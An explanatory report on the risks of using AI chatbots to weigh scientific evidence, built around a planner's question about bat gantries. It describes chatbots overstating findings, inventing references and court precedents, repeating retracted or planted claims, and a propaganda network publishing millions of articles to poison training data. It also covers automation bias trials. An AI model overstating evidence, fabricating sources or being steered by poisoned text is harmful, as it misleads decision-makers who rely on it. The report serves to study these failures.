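Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model they tried it on except Claude, and they don't know why. They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, a difference that only just missed the usual threshold for significance.

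They also compared three models' summaries of the full articles with summaries medical experts wrote for a journal's digest. The odds of a summary drawing a broad conclusion (the number that did divided by the number that didn't) were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles.

Changing a finding from the past tense to the present counts as overgeneralising. This may seem pedantic, since few doctors would be misled by "coffee does not increase" in place of "coffee did not increase", but the tense matters more when a study covers only a few places. "Few bats used the gantries" describes four structures in northern England, while "few bats use gantries" describes all gantries. The study didn't show the second claim, though it may be true.

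### Do newer models do any better?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the leading models of late 2026. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test of stated certainty. Five models, most of them small versions such as GPT-5.4-nano, rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average view of a group of human readers better than a typical member of the group did.

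Averaged over the tasks, the models changed how certain a finding sounded in 30% to 49% of cases. When asked to rewrite a finding as a newspaper would report it, two of them changed its certainty about 75% of the time. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The changes can build up when text is paraphrased repeatedly. A small Claude 4.5 model made radiology sentences more certain in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Evidence about a gantry might pass from a paper to a database summary, a consultant's report, a chatbot and a briefing note before anyone makes a decision.

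Larger or newer models are not necessarily as cautious as scientists, either. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them.

The two experiments had conflicting results on remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting a model's randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and they recommend it. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, which is much the same thing, made distortions of certainty more common. They also found that instructions in the prompt helped somewhat, whereas asking for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Both sets of results may be right, because Belem and colleagues used different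 models and prompts and measured certainty rather than breadth. But a planner can't count on either the randomness setting or prompt instructions to keep a summary accurate.

### What weighing the evidence involves

Even if the chatbot has found the real gantry studies and summarised each one faithfully, it still has to weigh them. It has to consider how each study was designed, how much data it includes, whether its results apply to the planner's road, and how uncertain the overall conclusion is.

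Even in a single study, a pooled percentage can mislead when most of the observations come from one site. Across the four English gantries, 885 of 1,343 bats (66%) crossed at traffic height, but 80% of those bats were at one road, the A66. If each road counts equally, the average is 53%, and the individual roads range from 15% at the A69 to 84% at the A595. A chatbot that reports "two-thirds of bats crossed at traffic height" has calculated correctly, but its figure mostly describes the A66.

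The observers watched gantries that were already standing, so the counts can't show how many bats would have crossed low at the same spots without the wires. High roadside banks, for instance, may have kept some bats above the traffic anyway.

Whether the results apply locally depends on the species and the landscape. A gantry wire at 6 metres might suit one bat species but be useless to another. The unqualified statement "gantries don't work" also understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out how few studies support it.

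A reviewer also has to consider unpublished studies. *Generics in science communication* points out that journals under-report results that show no effect. For example, a consultant whose gantry attracted no bats would have had little reason to write it up. Experts who combine studies learn to correct for this under-reporting, but a language model may not.

Qi and Pan tested a similar kind of weighing in medicine. The three chatbots had to recall trials, combine the results of five trials supplied to them, and recommend treatment for an imaginary patient. Their answers were fluent and medically plausible, but they made errors with numbers, were inconsistent in how rigorously they combined the trials, and left it unclear who was responsible for the recommendation.

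When Qi and Pan asked ChatGPT and Gemini five times for three key cancer trials, both named one famous trial every time, but their other choices varied. There are only three gantry studies, so a chatbot that left out the two British ones would make gantries look quite promising.

The philosophers Qi and Pan argue that chatbots lack three things that evidence-based medicine depends on: direct contact with patients, participation in the institutions that set and enforce standards of evidence, and the ability to take responsibility for their reasoning. The first point seems the weakest, because many good systematic reviewers have never met the patients in the trials they review. The other two matter more to a planner. A consultant who recommends a useless bat gantry can be questioned, can lose work and may answer to a professional body, although Britain's record with these gantries shows how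 weak those pressures can be.

The experiment was small. It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on two drug topics, without search or special instructions, so it can't show that chatbots will always be bad at weighing evidence.

### The case that models match human reviewers

Many researchers take a more favourable view. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three findings behind the belief that language models have largely solved summarising: people often prefer the models' summaries to human ones, AI judges score them higher, and they contain fewer hallucinations than the human summaries used for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier study in which the best models' summaries of clinical texts were preferable to human ones for completeness and correctness. The chatbots in Qi and Pan's recall test got 105 of 107 facts about the cancer trials right.

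People also exaggerate science. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings are inflated as they pass through the media. The medical experts who beat the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison were writing for other specialists, and a press office might have done no better than ChatGPT.

However, preference is a poor guide to whether a summary is faithful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* warns that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position or because it resembles their own writing. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during tuning also have a bias, rewarding confident, widely applicable statements over hedged ones. If so, some readers may prefer a model's summary partly because it overstates the result.

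The favourable results are also mostly about summarising a given text or recalling well-known facts. In the agent experiments, MS-Agent's searchers made mistakes in only 0.9% of their single-document summaries. So a planner could reasonably give a chatbot the 2012 paper and ask how many bats crossed at each height, then check a few of the numbers against the paper's tables. There is much less evidence that chatbots match a human reviewer at searching the literature and deciding whether gantries work.

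## What happens when the sources themselves are false?

A chatbot can quote its sources word for word and still mislead the planner. Suppose one chatbot invents a Scottish trial in which 80% of bats crossed a gantry safely, and a consultant includes the trial in a report. The planner's chatbot later finds the report, quotes the sentence about the trial and links to it. The planner opens the link, finds the sentence and looks no further.

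To discover this, the planner would have to search for the trial itself as well as the report that mentions it. A false statement is harder to catch in a journal article, because that is where a careful planner would check.

### Invented references in published papers

The best-known count of invented references is an audit of biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes it in detail. The team ran software over about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free research archive, and could check 97.1 million of their 126 million references. The software looked up each reference's identification number and compared the recorded title with the cited one. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title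 and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them contained it.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The rise is steep, but fabricated references are still rare. Even in early 2026, Topaz and colleagues found none in more than 99% of papers. Over the whole period they found 4,046, about one in every 24,000 references they checked, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

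An invented reference doesn't make a paper's findings false. If a team counts bats at an underpass and cites a non-existent paper in its introduction, the count may still be sound. Topaz told Retraction Watch, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that a correction is more proportionate than a retraction when the invented references are incidental. But two former editors of medical journals would retract any paper that contains an invented reference.

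Review articles are a bigger worry because they rest entirely on other people's studies, and their rate of fabricated references was 57% higher than that of other papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. The fabricated references were all on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, so a chatbot that found one would usually see no warning.

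The audit can't show who or what invented the references. Chatbots are an obvious possible cause, since the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with their help would have started to appear. But Practical Neurology notes that deliberate misconduct and "paper mills", businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, could also be causes. The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real works. Nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed.

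### A second count found far more

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 in just four collections of papers. One was PubMed Central, from which they took a 10% sample. The other three hold preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. To reach a full-year total, they assumed that the trends up to August continued.

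The researchers searched for the title of every reference and recorded the share they couldn't find. Some titles had always been untraceable because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they treated the share from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 100 of every 10,000 references were untraceable in 2022 and 127 are now, the method attributes 27 to invention, but it doesn't identify which references those are.

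In August 2025 this excess ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints to 1.91% in a collection covering social science and law. In PubMed Central it was 0.27%, or 27 per 10,000 references. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper in the same archive, and their figures for late 2025 work out to about 1.3 per 10,000, roughly one-twentieth of that rate.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team counted. Topaz and colleagues skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number, and an invented paper has no number of its own. Zhao and colleagues included such references, but their excess would also include any titles that have become harder to trace since 2022 for other reasons. The *Lancet* figure is almost certainly too low as a total. The larger one is harder to verify, because nobody can check a list of 146,932 references.

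Both teams found the problem spread thinly across papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few untraceable references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.02 points. Zhao and colleagues compared seven fields, including environmental science, and found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences. Other counts in computing show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with most of the papers from 2025.

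### Studies that journals have withdrawn

A journal retracts a paper when it learns of serious errors or fraud, but old copies stay online and other articles keep citing it. A chatbot may then summarise the paper accurately without mentioning the retraction.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested six general chatbots and three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus), all free, between June and September 2025. The team chose 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited, including one on treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine, and the five most recently retracted.

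For each paper, they asked the tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. They asked every question twice. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in an overview or list without a warning.

| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
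|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The second column matters more to a planner, who won't know in advance which paper to ask about. But a low number there doesn't prove that a tool recognised the retraction, since it may not have encountered the paper. The first column is a harsh measure because Labenbacher and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without stating that the journal had retracted it, even though that wording would make most readers cautious.

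The research tools did worst, possibly because they rely on databases that aren't updated often enough. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. Paid or newer versions may do better.

Models are bad at identifying retracted papers when they have to rely on memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, often explaining that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, although the abstracts predated the retractions. The models rarely mistook sound papers for retracted ones, doing so in about one in 900 answers when they read the full text.

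Thirteen of the 15 papers Labenbacher and colleagues tested were medical, and there seems to be no similar test on conservation studies. A conservation manager also has to watch for claims that nobody will ever retract. Outdated guidance, such as the 2001 British document on bat crossings, carries no warning when later counts undercut it.

### False pages on the web

Searching the web gives a chatbot newer information but also exposes it to whatever people have posted. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims circulating online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots' answers contained false information 35% of the time in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Ukrainian outlet Mezha reports that rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. It also cites a NewsGuard editor's explanation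 that chatbots used to decline some questions but now answer them from live search results.

In January 2026 the rate was still more than 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because NewsGuard asks only about claims it already knows to be false. In the 2025 test, some prompts were worded as if the false claim were true, and others were meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. That test covered politics, health, international affairs and companies, so it provides little evidence about false environmental claims.

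Some people publish false material specifically to influence chatbots. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a propaganda network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data rather than to reach human readers. In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. Desmarais reports that in a later test, six chatbots stated one fabricated story as fact, and several linked to the network's sites as their source.

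Far fewer pages than that can mislead a chatbot on an obscure subject. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens. They posted two blog entries and two preprints about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was made up.

By April 2024, Copilot was calling bixonimania, an invented disease, "relatively rare" and Gemini was explaining its cause, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström, who invented the disease, told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described the symptoms, chatbots suggested it only after ruling out more common conditions. ChatGPT was still inconsistent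 two years later, according to Futurism, describing the disease as probably made up and then, a few days later, as real.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how web pages become training data. But the chatbots' answers came so soon after the posts that some of the chatbots may have found the posts by searching. The hoax is worrying for conservation because it took so little text. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so nothing online contradicted it. The literature on a little-known conservation action is similarly thin, so a manufacturer's web page could easily make up much of what a search finds.

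### AI-written papers in evidence syntheses

A well-run evidence synthesis should protect the planner from a stray web page, because its authors search the research literature and read each study. In July 2025 Reynolds, Christie and colleagues, several of whom work with the Conservation Evidence database, warned in *Nature* that this protection could fail. The University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed literature reviews or derail them entirely?* summarises their fear that language models will flood the literature with convincing fake papers and doctored data. Systematic reviews already cite retracted papers unknowingly, and most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after someone has notified their authors.

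In March 2025 the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. This shows how convincing an AI-written paper can be, but the paper wasn't fraudulent, because the system had devised and run real experiments. An AI-written paper, like a human one, does harm when its data are false or its analysis is poor.

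The number of weak papers appears to be rising sharply. The website AIhub reports that health studies examining a single factor rose from an average of four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Many of these studies may be accurate within their narrow scope. The count doesn't show how many used AI or how many contain invented data.

Conservation is especially vulnerable because so few studies test each action. The database's assessment of gantries is based on three studies. If somebody published the Scottish trial as a complete paper, with invented counts and a plausible method, it would be one of four studies and the only one clearly in favour of gantries. A reviewer could check whether the gantry exists by looking at the road, but invented counts from a real gantry would be much harder to detect.

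Reynolds, Christie and colleagues propose a network of "living" evidence databases that continually add new studies, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results, with people overseeing the work. Madhavapeddy (2025), in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, adds that each government should be able to build its own. Such a system could correct a review much faster once someone has exposed a fake study, but exposing fakes would remain difficult.

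### Has the loop closed?

The larger fear is a loop in which a chatbot invents a claim, an author publishes it, databases list it, and later chatbots learn it as fact. Bixonimania completed most of this loop, though a person started it deliberately. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the hoax preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, but she gives no before-and-after measurements.

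Chatbots invent some references by accident, and researchers have observed only part of how these references spread. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Authors publish invented references | Observed. About 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints survived into the journal version (Zhao and colleagues) |
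| Search engines list them | Observed. Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that nobody can trace (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Other papers repeat them | Reported by Topaz, without a count |
| Chatbots find and repeat them | Observed for the planted disease only |
| New models learn them in training | Feared |
| They change a synthesis's conclusions | Feared |

The fear about training is reasonable, because developers often train models on the same open-access papers that Zhao and colleagues examined. But a single invented reference might have little effect on a model unless other authors copy it. Developers can also filter their training data. TildeOpen's developers removed websites known for disinformation, including the propaganda network, before training the model. However, blocking websites won't remove an invented trial from a respectable journal. A chatbot with web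 search could also find that trial without having been trained on it, and could find the consultant's report the day it goes online.

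## How do wrong answers become wrong decisions?

An invented trial does harm only if somebody acts on it. The planner might ignore the chatbot, check its sources or order a gantry, so the risk depends on which of these things people tend to do. Most of the experiments on this come from medicine, where researchers can write a case with a known right answer and see who gets it right. Applying the results to road planning is an extrapolation, but in both fields someone reads a confident answer on a technical subject and has to decide whether to trust it.

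### People with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

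The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the level of care and significantly better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

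The conversations show where the right answers went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users often left out facts that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

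Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions users finally listed were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% correct.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

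A planner who asks "Do bat gantries work?" could run into the same problems. The question leaves out the species, the height of the roadside banks and whether the road has been built. If the chatbot suggests both a gantry and an underpass, the planner still has to pick the better one.

Bean and colleagues ran the experiment between August and October 2024, so the models are now two years old. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem in identifying conditions, since the old models already got about 95% of them right on their own. A newer model might help more by asking better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would improve results for real users.

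Standard tests don't reliably predict how well people will do with a chatbot's help. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated users, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. However, the human participants were imagining an illness for a small payment, and might have taken more care over a real one.

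### Readers are poor judges of an answer

Users choose badly partly because a chatbot's good and bad answers look alike. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States to read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate how likely each was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had calculated.

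When one right answer and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on exam questions. The overestimate may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time.

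Expressions of doubt such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, and readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal probability. But their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An honest expression of doubt can prompt a planner to check further, but the planner still needs to know where to find a better answer.

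The experiment also used old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). The problem may be different with models that express uncertainty more carefully.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites their argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes the bias to limited attention. Checking takes effort, and busy people do less of it when a machine has usually been right.

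*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
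|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of these mammograms wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the everyday risk, because the researchers built up trust and then supplied many errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found the clearest form of the bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the errors more severe.

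Chatbots may cause more automation bias than older tools because they give reasons in fluent prose instead of just a rating. The effect of longer explanations in Steyvers' experiment is consistent with this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the link plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review also reports that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong output more often. Both risks apply to a planner who isn't a bat ecologist and would have to find and read three studies to check one sentence. A sycophantic answer that favours the planner's preferred option would make checking seem even less necessary.

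### AI advice can improve decisions

Professionals may still do better with AI than without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a series of randomised trials with doctors. In an early one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnoses. In a later one, doctors using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. But doctors working with AI didn't reliably outperform the AI alone.

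In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied when doctors change their minds. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system that searches a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. This makes CORA more specialised than a general chatbot. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

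| Doctor's answer alone | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

CORA helped the doctors correct almost five errors for every new one they made. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one.

Citations strongly influenced these choices. Chanda and colleagues had asked the doctors to judge whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Supporting citations were normally a sign that CORA was right. Its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

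The numbers are small, and the experiment can't show that the citations changed the doctors' minds. A doctor who found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that opening the links may not be enough to protect a planner from a wrong answer. A real paper that supports only part of a claim, which Jeong found to be very common, could be more persuasive than no paper.

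People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who saw correct advice. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it.

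A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who also saw warnings about the accuracy of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. People can evidently adjust their trust if they are told when to be careful.

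### From better records to better outcomes

These experiments used written cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an AI adviser with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

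Officers with the adviser had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the results slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Treatment failure was rare, so even a trial this large could have missed a modest benefit.

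The officers may have trusted the adviser too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about following the advice unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the officers probably often failed to act on good advice. Another clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help and found no sign that those with help had copied its assessments.

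The most useful finding for conservation may be that records can improve without outcomes improving. A chatbot could greatly improve a planner's report on bat crossings, with clearer reasoning and more references, without changing the number of bats killed on the road.

### Invented sources in official documents

Outside experiments, people notice invented references more easily than bad judgement. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, collects five cases in which hallucinated text or citations from AI slipped into official or semi-official documents and embarrassed governments.

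A larger dispute began that same month, June 2026, when the US Department of Health and Human Services rewrote the rules of its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. Public Citizen's *Hennepin County v. HHS*, which sides with the department's opponents, says the department announced new funding terms and cancelled most existing awards within 72 hours. The new terms required every funded programme to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works.

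The funding notices cited seven articles in support of this idea. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), two of them did not exist. Three more citations named real researchers but credited their work to journals that had never published it. The researchers had published similar articles elsewhere, but these didn't support the department's claims. The notices cited one for a claim about adolescents' sexual decisions, but the real article was about infections among adults with several partners.

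Kate Talmor, an attorney for the organisations suing the department, found the errors by checking each reference. The organisations were two counties and two non-profit groups that had lost money under the changes (Education Week, 2026). On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department, within limits, from implementing the policy until a final ruling. The order doesn't decide who will win the case (HealthDay, *Community health grants spared for now*).

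Judge Cooper called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference from the pattern of errors and doesn't establish who used which tool.

The invented articles probably didn't cause the policy. The department seems to have wanted to promote body literacy and then needed evidence for it, because the law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. Crosscheck points out that the department admitted in its own notice to a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The references made the policy look better supported than it was, and once Talmor exposed them, they became part of the case against it. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, Cooper found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and the evidence insufficient.

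### Invented precedents in court

In at least two cases, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, has cited court rulings that don't exist. In one, two people were appealing against extradition. Law Gazette reports that the CPS cited two invented rulings to show that courts still followed a 2008 House of Lords decision. A junior barrister then repeated them in another document.

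Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody noticed the hallucinated cases when the court considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed. The junior barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the appellants' side did. The prosecution's barristers then left them out of their main written argument, but didn't tell the court that the earlier citations were false.

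The judge dismissed the appeals anyway, so the false rulings don't seem to have changed the result. He accepted the CPS's apology and treated the episode as a warning about using AI for legal research without proper oversight. According to Legal Futures, he also said such an error could have had serious consequences in other circumstances.

A separate judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), concerns a senior prosecutor who cited an invented precedent in the High Court. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understands that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The claim that AI was involved rests on the newspaper's reporting, but if it is correct, the prosecutor may not have set out to consult a chatbot.

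According to the same article, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of AI-related errors in UK legal cases. It had reached 101 entries, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee thinks there may be many more, because lower courts often don't publish their decisions.

### A false footnote or a changed decision?

We can judge whether a false reference mattered by asking whether the decision would have been different without it. In the extradition case, the decision evidently would have been the same. In the US health case, the department would probably have adopted the same policy, though it might have had more trouble defending it in writing.

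An older medical example, which didn't involve a chatbot, shows how a computer's error can change treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

If the council has already ordered the gantry, a consultant may add the invented Scottish gantry trial to the report to make the choice look well supported. If the planner is still choosing between a gantry and an underpass, they could base the decision on the trial's figure of 80% safe crossings. The finished report might look the same in both cases, so an auditor who finds the false reference would also need emails, drafts or interviews to know whether it affected the decision.

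Even a reference added after a decision has been made can do harm. It can persuade a reviewer to approve a weak proposal they would otherwise have rejected for lack of evidence, and later planners may copy the reference into reports that inform decisions not yet made.

### A warning for conservation

Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) forecast this kind of harm in conservation in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. A horizon scan is a structured attempt to spot problems before they become widespread. Fourteen biodiversity professionals proposed 51 issues and scored them anonymously. They assigned two "cynics" to criticise each shortlisted issue, then settled on ten that they thought could matter over the next five to ten years.

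One of the ten is AI analysis that is "user-friendly, but expert-free". Seymour and colleagues warn that people with little training can now produce reports that look comprehensive, and that users put AI output uncritically into research, planning and environmental impact assessments. They think AI could soon be the main tool of land-use planners and government regulators. If so, the person who writes an assessment and the official who reviews it might both rely on a chatbot without knowing the site.

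This is expert judgement about a risk, and Seymour and colleagues don't identify a plan or permit that went wrong because of a chatbot. Their figures for invented material, 28.6% for ChatGPT 4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard, come from medical literature reviews and from models that are now very old, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots would invent material today. The argument about missing expertise doesn't depend on those figures. Seymour and colleagues also note that ecologists are getting less field experience, which leaves fewer people able to see that a fluent report doesn't fit the place it describes.

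Errors like these could easily go unnoticed. In both the health case and the extradition case, the opposing side's lawyers had a strong reason to check every citation. A road scheme may have objectors, but often nobody is paid to look for mistakes that could harm the bats, and the planning officer may have dozens of other applications to read.

Known incidents also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove. Anyone can show that a journal never published an article the chatbot cited. But if a chatbot recommends planting trees on a savanna and cites real studies of forests, a critic needs ecological knowledge to explain the error, and the planner can defend the choice as a matter of judgement.

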